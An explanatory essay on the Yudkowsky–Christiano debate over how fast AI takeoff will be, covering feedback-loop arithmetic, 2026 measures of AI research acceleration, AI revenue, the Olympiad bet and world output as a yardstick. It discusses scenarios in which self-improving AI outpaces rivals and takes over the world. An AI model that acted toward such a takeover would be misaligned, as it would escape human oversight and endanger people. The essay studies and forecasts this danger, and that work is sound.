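Yudkowsky thought Christiano's answer about mediocre self-improvement misunderstood feedback loops, and gave the example of a nuclear reactor. In a chain reaction, each neutron produces an average of k neutrons in the next generation, so the reaction dies away if k is below 1 and grows if k is above 1. After 5,000 generations, a reactor with a k of 0.999 has about 0.007 times the neutrons it started with, while one with a k of 1.001 has about 148 times as many. A 0.2 percent difference in k therefore produces a 22,000-fold difference in output.

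The speed of the change depends on how long a generation lasts, which for neutrons is a small fraction of a second. If one round of AI improving AI took a week, 5,000 rounds would take 96 years, and a system with a factor of 1.001 would need 13 years to double. With a factor of 2, it would grow about a thousandfold in ten weeks. The analogy therefore supports a sudden takeoff only if the rounds are very short, or if one advance carries AI well past the threshold.

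It also leaves out the human researchers, who keep supplying new improvements. If each human improvement leads to k further ones, and each of those to k more, the total is 1/(1 − k). That is 2 when k is 0.5, 10 when k is 0.9 and 1,000 when k is 0.999. If k rises slowly, research will already be moving much faster before the process can sustain itself, which is what Christiano expects. If k rises quickly compared with the length of a round, this early acceleration won't have time to show.

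In the 2021 dialogue, Christiano described a gradual version of the same feedback. AI might first double the speed of the whole field of AI research, then double it again after another 6 months, and again after 3. If the first doubling took 12 months and each later one took half as long as the one before, all the doublings together would take 24 months. Research would be eight times as fast after 21 months, and every later doubling would happen in the last three. The end would be extremely fast, but people would have seen research accelerate for nearly two years.

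This differs from Yudkowsky's picture in the doubling time when AI takes over from human researchers. Christiano thinks AI will overtake humans when it is about as fast as they are, so the series of doubling times starts at about a year. He asked why AI would overtake humans only once it could double its ability in 10 seconds, since a slower version should have taken off first. He thought cultural evolution had likewise overtaken biological evolution when the two were about equally fast.

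Yudkowsky doubted that such a moment could be found in human prehistory. In about 10,000 years, a very short time by evolutionary standards, people went from being mediocre at improving their own thinking to being barely able to build AI. By analogy, he thought AI might go from mediocre to great at improving itself in only a month, or even an hour.

Christiano's argument assumes that people will use each AI system to speed up research as soon as it can help. He said a hard takeoff was very likely if people held off, whether by choice or for reasons unrelated to AI's abilities, and then one day started. By then, AI would have far surpassed human researchers, and the first doubling in the series would be much shorter.

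### Measurements from 2026

Yudkowsky also doubted that anyone could measure the speed of AI research. Like the reader who objected to Raemon's graph, he asked what would go on the vertical axis. Christiano suggested tracking how much computing power a given task requires as technology improves. Yudkowsky agreed that this would be interesting but did not think it was obviously relevant to anything important.

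*TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) used a related measure to test how well AI designs experiments and draws conclusions from them. In eight open-ended AI research tasks, each model chose the experiments and a fixed coding agent carried them out. Sherburn compared the models with the best attempt on each task by 24 human experts. A model gets a multiplier of 2 if it matches the score of that best attempt using half as much computing power for experiments. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, got 2.3 (95 percent confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37).

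The multiplier of the leading models doubled every 14 months until December 2025 and has doubled about every 3 months since. But Sherburn found no change in the growth of the models' final scores, which kept doubling about every 14.6 months. Both results can be true, because when extra experiments barely raise the expert's score, the expert would need much more computing power to match a slightly better result. Whether AI's research ability has accelerated therefore depends on which measure matters more for progress.

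A second sign of acceleration comes from OpenAI's record of pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts unseen text after the first stage of training. Pachocki (2026) published the record in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, and Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) analysed it for the evaluation organisation METR in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*. The record covers 13 models since GPT-3.5, all tested on the same sample of OpenAI's code. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast.

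This is a sharp acceleration, but AI Impacts would not count it as a discontinuity. At 7.1 times the old pace, the fitted line gains about six years on the old trend every calendar year, so by late November it was about four and a half years ahead. Even a single jump of that size would fall short of the ten years AI Impacts requires.

The figures also do not show that AI caused the change. The LessWrong user gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, proposed a more ordinary default explanation, in which OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for about two years, then solved the problem and applied the human research and computing power that had accumulated in the meantime. If so, the pace should fall once that backlog is used up, whereas it should keep rising if AI is driving it. Nine months of data is not yet enough to tell which is happening.

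Loss is also an incomplete measure of ability. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, notes that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had about the same pretraining loss but scored 127 and 149 on a measure of capability. Much of the difference came from reinforcement learning, a later stage of training that rewards successful behaviour. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, also notes that loss doesn't account for this stage.

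Results on broader measures are mixed. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found an acceleration in three of four measures, around when models trained to reason step by step appeared. The fourth, which allows a model only five attempts at writing working code and no outside tools, fitted a single straight line. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports that METR found no break in two general indices of capability to match the 2026 break in loss.

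Christiano's milestone was AI that doubles the pace of AI research as a whole, after allowing for every bottleneck. Anthropic has reported that its contributors merge eight times as much code a day as they did before AI. In METR's *Notes*, Thomas Kwa argued in July 2026 that this implies coding agents alone make the company's individual researchers more than twice as productive. By his estimate, productivity has risen much less than code output, and the field as a whole also has to wait for experiments and computing power. Full automation is further off. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen, 2026) reports early evidence from a test called InnovationEval that AI cannot yet do it.

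## What did the 2021 dialogues predict, and what has happened since?

Yudkowsky did not answer Christiano's essay at length until three and a half years after it appeared. In April 2019, a LessWrong user asked where the rebuttals were. Christiano and AI Impacts had published strong cases against a sudden takeoff 14 months earlier, and the user had seen no established researcher reply in more than a comment. As time passed without a longer reply, the user thought it less likely that believers in fast takeoff were right.

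Bensinger answered that MIRI had not had time to write a proper response, and asked readers not to mistake the delay for agreement. He compared the two sides to people arguing about an atomic bomb before understanding nuclear physics. If one pictures a better kind of TNT and the other a small sun, they will expect very different explosions.

Lukas Gloor gave a longer answer in *Rebuttal of Christiano and AI Impacts on takeoff speeds* (2019), though he did not count himself a firm believer in fast takeoff. He suggested that the key insight might be knowing how to learn, especially how to tell good ideas from bad ones. He thought that many copies of his 12-year-old self, given the whole internet and a thousand years of subjective time, would produce little of value, while copies of his 19-year-old self might produce a great deal. He did not find it obvious that the change between those ages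 would be gradual. He also argued that takeoff could be abrupt without any discontinuity, because if ability rises steeply enough with research, a project two months ahead of its rivals might be able to overpower them.

Yudkowsky went through the essay on 14 September 2021, at Richard Ngo's request, and debated Christiano by chat the same night. In the transcript, Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021), Yudkowsky complained that people who believed such essays kept getting caught off guard, most recently by GPT-3 and by AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's program for predicting protein shapes. Christiano replied that Yudkowsky could not claim these as victories unless he said beforehand what he expected. He thought Yudkowsky's views had done badly on 2015 to 2020. Yudkowsky agreed that he had been wrong about those years, but said this was only because events had gone even further from Hanson's view than he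 had expected.

### A crowded path or a neglected one

Christiano expects AGI to come from an industry that has already invested trillions of dollars. He expects many companies to have tried the easy improvements by then, so nobody could get far ahead by finding one. He thought AlphaGo had jumped ahead because individual programmers had written most Go programs until a large laboratory took up the problem. Even so, he estimated the jump at only a few years of progress.

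Yudkowsky thought the money might go in slightly the wrong direction, so that somebody could spend $1 billion on the approach that leads to AGI before anyone else had spent $100 million on it. The Wright brothers' aeroplane accounted for a tiny part of spending on transport, and the first atomic pile for a tiny part of military research. He borrowed the investor Peter Thiel's idea of "secrets", facts that people could discover but few have. In his view, Christiano's scenario needs a world with no such secrets about AGI, where several groups fund every profitable approach as soon as anyone knows of it. A world that efficient would have had vaccine factories ready on the first day of Covid. Even in chipmaking, where companies invest billions, the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC had an advantage its rivals lacked.

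In a later discussion on LessWrong, a commenter pointed out that Christiano's prediction depends on how broadly a field is defined. When the Wright brothers started, few people were working on heavier-than-air flight, but a fairly large number were working on flight as a whole, including balloons and airships. After any surprise, a defender of gradual progress can say that hardly anyone else was working in the winner's specific area.

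Christiano replied that a new approach usually starts out worse than the old one but improves faster. In important fields, he argued, people notice and invest before it overtakes the old one, so an observer can track both and see the change coming. Another commenter drew the opposite conclusion from the same pattern, because a new approach attracts little money while it is worse, which leaves more room for rapid improvement once everybody switches. Christiano's reply is convincing for cars and solar panels, which took years to improve. For AI, the amount of warning depends on how fast the new approach improves, and the two sides disagree about that too.

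Christiano was not very confident in any of this. He put about 30 percent on a fast takeoff and 10 to 20 percent on the more extreme world that Yudkowsky described. He had meant the threshold in his doubling test to be more abrupt than anything in history. But a commenter told him that, in one set of historical estimates, AI Impacts had found two times around the agricultural revolution when output doubled without first doubling over a period four times as long. Christiano doubted the estimates but accepted that he had been wrong.

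### What each view rules out

Yudkowsky and Christiano struggled to find anything to bet on, because Yudkowsky expected the world to look fairly ordinary until the end. He thought regulation would stop most useful AI from affecting the economy. He argued that scientists can already design a vaccine in a day but it takes years to get permission to sell it, and that aircraft, medical devices and housing face similar obstacles. Christiano thought it unlikely that the whole world would refuse better factories, robots, solar panels and mining equipment.

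| Event before AI takes over | Christiano | Yudkowsky |
|---|---|---|
| AI earns steadily more in some industries | Expected | Possible |
| Investment in AI reaches trillions of dollars, with revenue on the same scale | Expected | Nearly ruled out |
| World output grows 10 percent in a year because of AI | Very likely | Difficult, but possible |
| World output doubles over four years | Likely | Nearly ruled out |
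| A prototype from a neglected approach overtakes a heavily funded industry | Unlikely | Quite likely |

Rising AI revenue fits both views until it becomes very large. According to Astral Codex Ten, Christiano expects steady growth and Yudkowsky expects steady growth until everybody suddenly dies, so the two predictions look the same before that point.

The debate moved some readers towards Yudkowsky's view. On the forecasting site Metaculus, the estimated chance of a slow takeoff fell by about 4 percentage points, to 69 percent. In an informal survey on a scale from 1 (strongly Christiano) to 9 (strongly Yudkowsky), the median answer rose from 5 to 7.

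### Investment and revenue

In 2021 Christiano guessed that the world spent about $10 billion a year on AI research and $100 billion on hardware research. He expected spending to reach the trillions eventually, with AI revenue probably in the trillions as well. Yudkowsky said this sounded "pretty darn prohibited" on his model and asked for something earlier to bet on.

*The tables have turned on AI sceptics* (2026) cites a report that Anthropic alone was approaching $45 billion a year in revenue by early May 2026. That is far below the trillions that Yudkowsky thought his model ruled out, so revenue does not yet distinguish between the two views.

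Christiano also said he would move towards Yudkowsky's view if the world went from spending $100 billion on AI research in all of history to spending $1 trillion in a single year. This is because nobody could then assume that earlier investment had used up the easy improvements.

His most specific forecast was about Codex, OpenAI's coding assistant, which had just come out. He suggested that its revenue would quickly reach some level below $10 million a year and then double every year. Five doublings from $10 million give $320 million, which is about 0.7 percent of Anthropic's $45 billion in revenue. Coding almost certainly accounts for a much larger share of that revenue, so as a forecast for coding assistants in general, his was almost certainly much too low.

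Yudkowsky made no forecast of his own. He said he would have no right to be surprised if the technology stagnated for five years, or if it leapt ahead within two and programmers adopted it everywhere. He suggested counting smooth exponential growth in income as a win for Christiano and "jumpier" growth as a win for himself, but they never agreed on a measure. He said that if he had to bet on a big jump in income, he would choose a lightly regulated business such as coding.

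Company-wide revenue gives some idea of how abruptly AI has gained economic value. *The tables have turned on AI sceptics* puts revenue growth in 2025 at 200 to 300 percent for OpenAI and about 800 percent for Anthropic, and notes that companies already earning billions almost never exceed 100 percent. Anthropic then tripled its revenue in one quarter of 2026, though the post warns against projecting that pace over the rest of the year. This growth is uneven and far faster than Christiano's annual doubling, but it isn't a prototype going from no value to enormous value in one step.

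Christiano did worse on Nvidia, which makes most of the chips used to train AI. He thought Nvidia was charging about ten times what its chips cost, that competitors would erode this margin, and that its shares would fall behind those of other companies exposed to AI. He had already lost a version of this bet over the previous year, when his other semiconductor shares rose 50 percent and Nvidia rose 70 percent, but he said this made him like the bet more. A former MIRI employee who reread part of the dialogue in 2025 judged that Christiano was wrong about Nvidia but did mildly better than Yudkowsky overall, because he had predicted larger investment and revenue and smoother progress in coding.

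In 2023 Christiano proposed a way to use AI revenue as evidence about takeoff speed. Suppose that, if takeoff is fast, AI's annual revenue just before it is equally likely to fall in each of the six tenfold ranges between $10 million and $10 trillion. Passing $1 billion without a fast takeoff rules out two of these ranges, which should shift the odds towards slow takeoff by a factor of 3/2. Passing $100 billion rules out four, and the factor is 3. In 2026 one commenter estimated AI companies' revenue at about 0.4 percent of US output, or a little over $100 billion. That would reduce Christiano's 30 percent chance of a fast takeoff to about 12 percent.

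A critic objected that Christiano was inventing a prediction for his opponents. People who expect a new kind of AI to take off suddenly may have no opinion about how much language models will earn first, just as physicists can't use conservation of energy to predict how quickly tritium decays. The critic added that translation alone was a $60 billion industry, so nobody should have expected AI revenue to stop below $1 billion. Christiano answered that anyone who expects a fast takeoff must believe that earlier AI won't transform the world, and so must put a limit on its revenue somewhere. He is right, but how much AI revenue so far should change someone's mind depends on where they put that limit. Someone who always put it between $1 trillion and $10 trillion has learned almost nothing yet.

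### The Olympiad bet

Christiano and Yudkowsky managed to put numbers on only one disagreement, which was about the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for secondary-school students. In *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, Christiano gave an 8 percent chance that an AI built before the contest could win a gold medal in any year from 2022 to 2025, while Yudkowsky gave at least 16 percent. Christiano gave a 4 percent chance that an AI would solve the hardest problem, and thought a silver or bronze medal was much more likely than gold.

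Yudkowsky had given a gold medal twice the probability that Christiano had, so that outcome would earn him one bit of credit. An observer who had trusted them equally should then trust Yudkowsky twice as much as Christiano. Without a gold medal, the same observer should trust Christiano about 1.1 times as much as Yudkowsky (0.92/0.84). A commenter thought a twofold shift was far too large because neither man had spent much effort on the question, and Christiano agreed that it would be reasonable to update very little.

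Shortly before the July 2025 contest, Epoch AI's *What will the IMO tell us about AI math capabilities* noted that no AI had yet reached a gold-medal score. OpenAI and Google both reached one that month. The prediction market on the question resolved in Yudkowsky's favour, which Christiano confirmed. Both companies reported that their systems had solved five of the six problems and missed the last. Christiano had said that a gold without the hardest problem would change his mind somewhat less.

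Before the contest, a commenter who had helped run a similar competition warned that a program made of specialised solvers might win gold in a lucky year. In 2015, for example, it might have scored 35 points out of 42 by solving the five easiest problems, without any broad mathematical ability. The winning systems in 2025 were instead built on language models.

Christiano had written that losing might raise his chance of a hard takeoff from 30 to 50 percent, because it would be evidence that engineering effort mattered more than the steady scaling of models. But he also wrote that the result would be weak evidence about the main dispute, because few people had invested in automated theorem proving, its economic value was low, and there was hardly any earlier trend to break. A jump there is compatible with smooth progress in crowded fields. Going from 30 to 50 percent multiplies the odds by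 7/3, while his revenue argument divides them by 3. If both apply in full, his estimate becomes 25 percent, close to the original 30.

### World output as a yardstick

Before settling on the Olympiad, Yudkowsky listed three events that seemed more likely on Christiano's view than on his own: average programmers earning $10 million a year, $10 trillion spent to train a single model, and world output doubling in four years. Christiano did not expect the first either, and he expected the second only after people had faced the danger from misaligned AI.

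On the third, Christiano made a counter-offer, preserved in another copy of *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*. He gave a 25 percent chance of four consecutive years before 2045 with more than 10 percent real growth, clearly due to automation. This condition is easier to meet than his original test, since four years of 10 percent growth raise output by only 46 percent. Yudkowsky would win if, for example, output grew by 50 percent in one year after growing by less than 10 percent the year before. Christiano was dissatisfied that the bet could pay Yudkowsky only shortly before the end of the world.

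World output has not grown by 10 percent in any year since the dialogue. Yudkowsky said that such growth, if AI clearly caused it, would look like the start of what Christiano predicted. Its absence so far fits both views, since neither gave a date by which it should have happened.

Daniel Kokotajlo argues in *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds* that economic growth may be the wrong thing to watch, because what matters is the point of no return, after which people can no longer prevent a disaster. If all the strategically important skills arrive together, that point will come shortly before output accelerates. If they arrive separately, the skills that make the economy grow may come before or after the dangerous ones. Either way, growth figures may give no useful warning. A commenter added that major technologies such as the steam engine tend to arrive well before the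 growth they cause, and can slow growth for a while as businesses pay to reorganise.

Output is also hard to value if AI companies use most of their AI to improve AI, because much of what it produces never reaches a customer. One respondent to *A “slow takeoff” might still look fast* accepts that takeoff could be fast by some measures of output and slow by others, depending on the value placed on AI research. The respondent suggests using the valuations that "alien accountants" would assign, and considers a fast takeoff fairly unlikely on that basis. But nobody can check those valuations while takeoff is happening, so this version of the claim loses much of the precision that made the doubling test attractive.

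### The dispute over who was right

Some LessWrong users came to think that the slow-takeoff side had largely won the argument. Others replied that the real test had not yet started. One of them wrote that the disagreement had always been mainly about what happens once AI can do AI research by itself, and that the smooth progress before that point was only mildly surprising. This user offered to bet at two to one that the central predictions of Christiano's essay would turn out false.

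In 2025 the debate resumed over a diagram that placed the village idiot and Einstein almost side by side on a scale of intelligence, which suggested that AI would pass from one to the other very quickly. Yudkowsky conceded that he had been wrong about how long this would take. A reader thought he had conceded too early, because language models could barely reason until December 2024 and won Olympiad gold eight months later. The former MIRI employee replied that a few years was still far slower than Yudkowsky's old forecast of weeks or hours.

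Another participant asked what evidence about takeoff there could be when world output had not doubled in four years or shown any visible effect from AI. One answer was that takeoff had begun in an unexpected form, with systems that were better than most people at some things but were not yet AGI. The reply was that Christiano had predicted a world already in upheaval before the most powerful AI arrived, so a takeoff that began in a world this normal would count as fast in his terms.

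A 2026 post on LessWrong took this last argument further. Any business could by then buy access to very capable AI, yet the wider economy had changed surprisingly little. The post called this a win for Yudkowsky. A commenter answered that revenue was growing at least threefold a year and would probably pass $1 trillion before AI could easily take over the world. The commenter considered this less than Christiano had expected, but still closer to his view than to Yudkowsky's.

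The date of AGI may matter more to the doubling test than any of these results. Kokotajlo pointed out after the dialogues that if AGI arrives in 2030, world output should double during 2029, having already doubled between 2025 and 2028. There is no sign of this so far. According to Kokotajlo, Christiano had said that AGI within ten years would probably mean a fast takeoff. Each further year of ordinary growth therefore makes a slow takeoff harder to reconcile with early AGI, even if AI's abilities keep improving smoothly.
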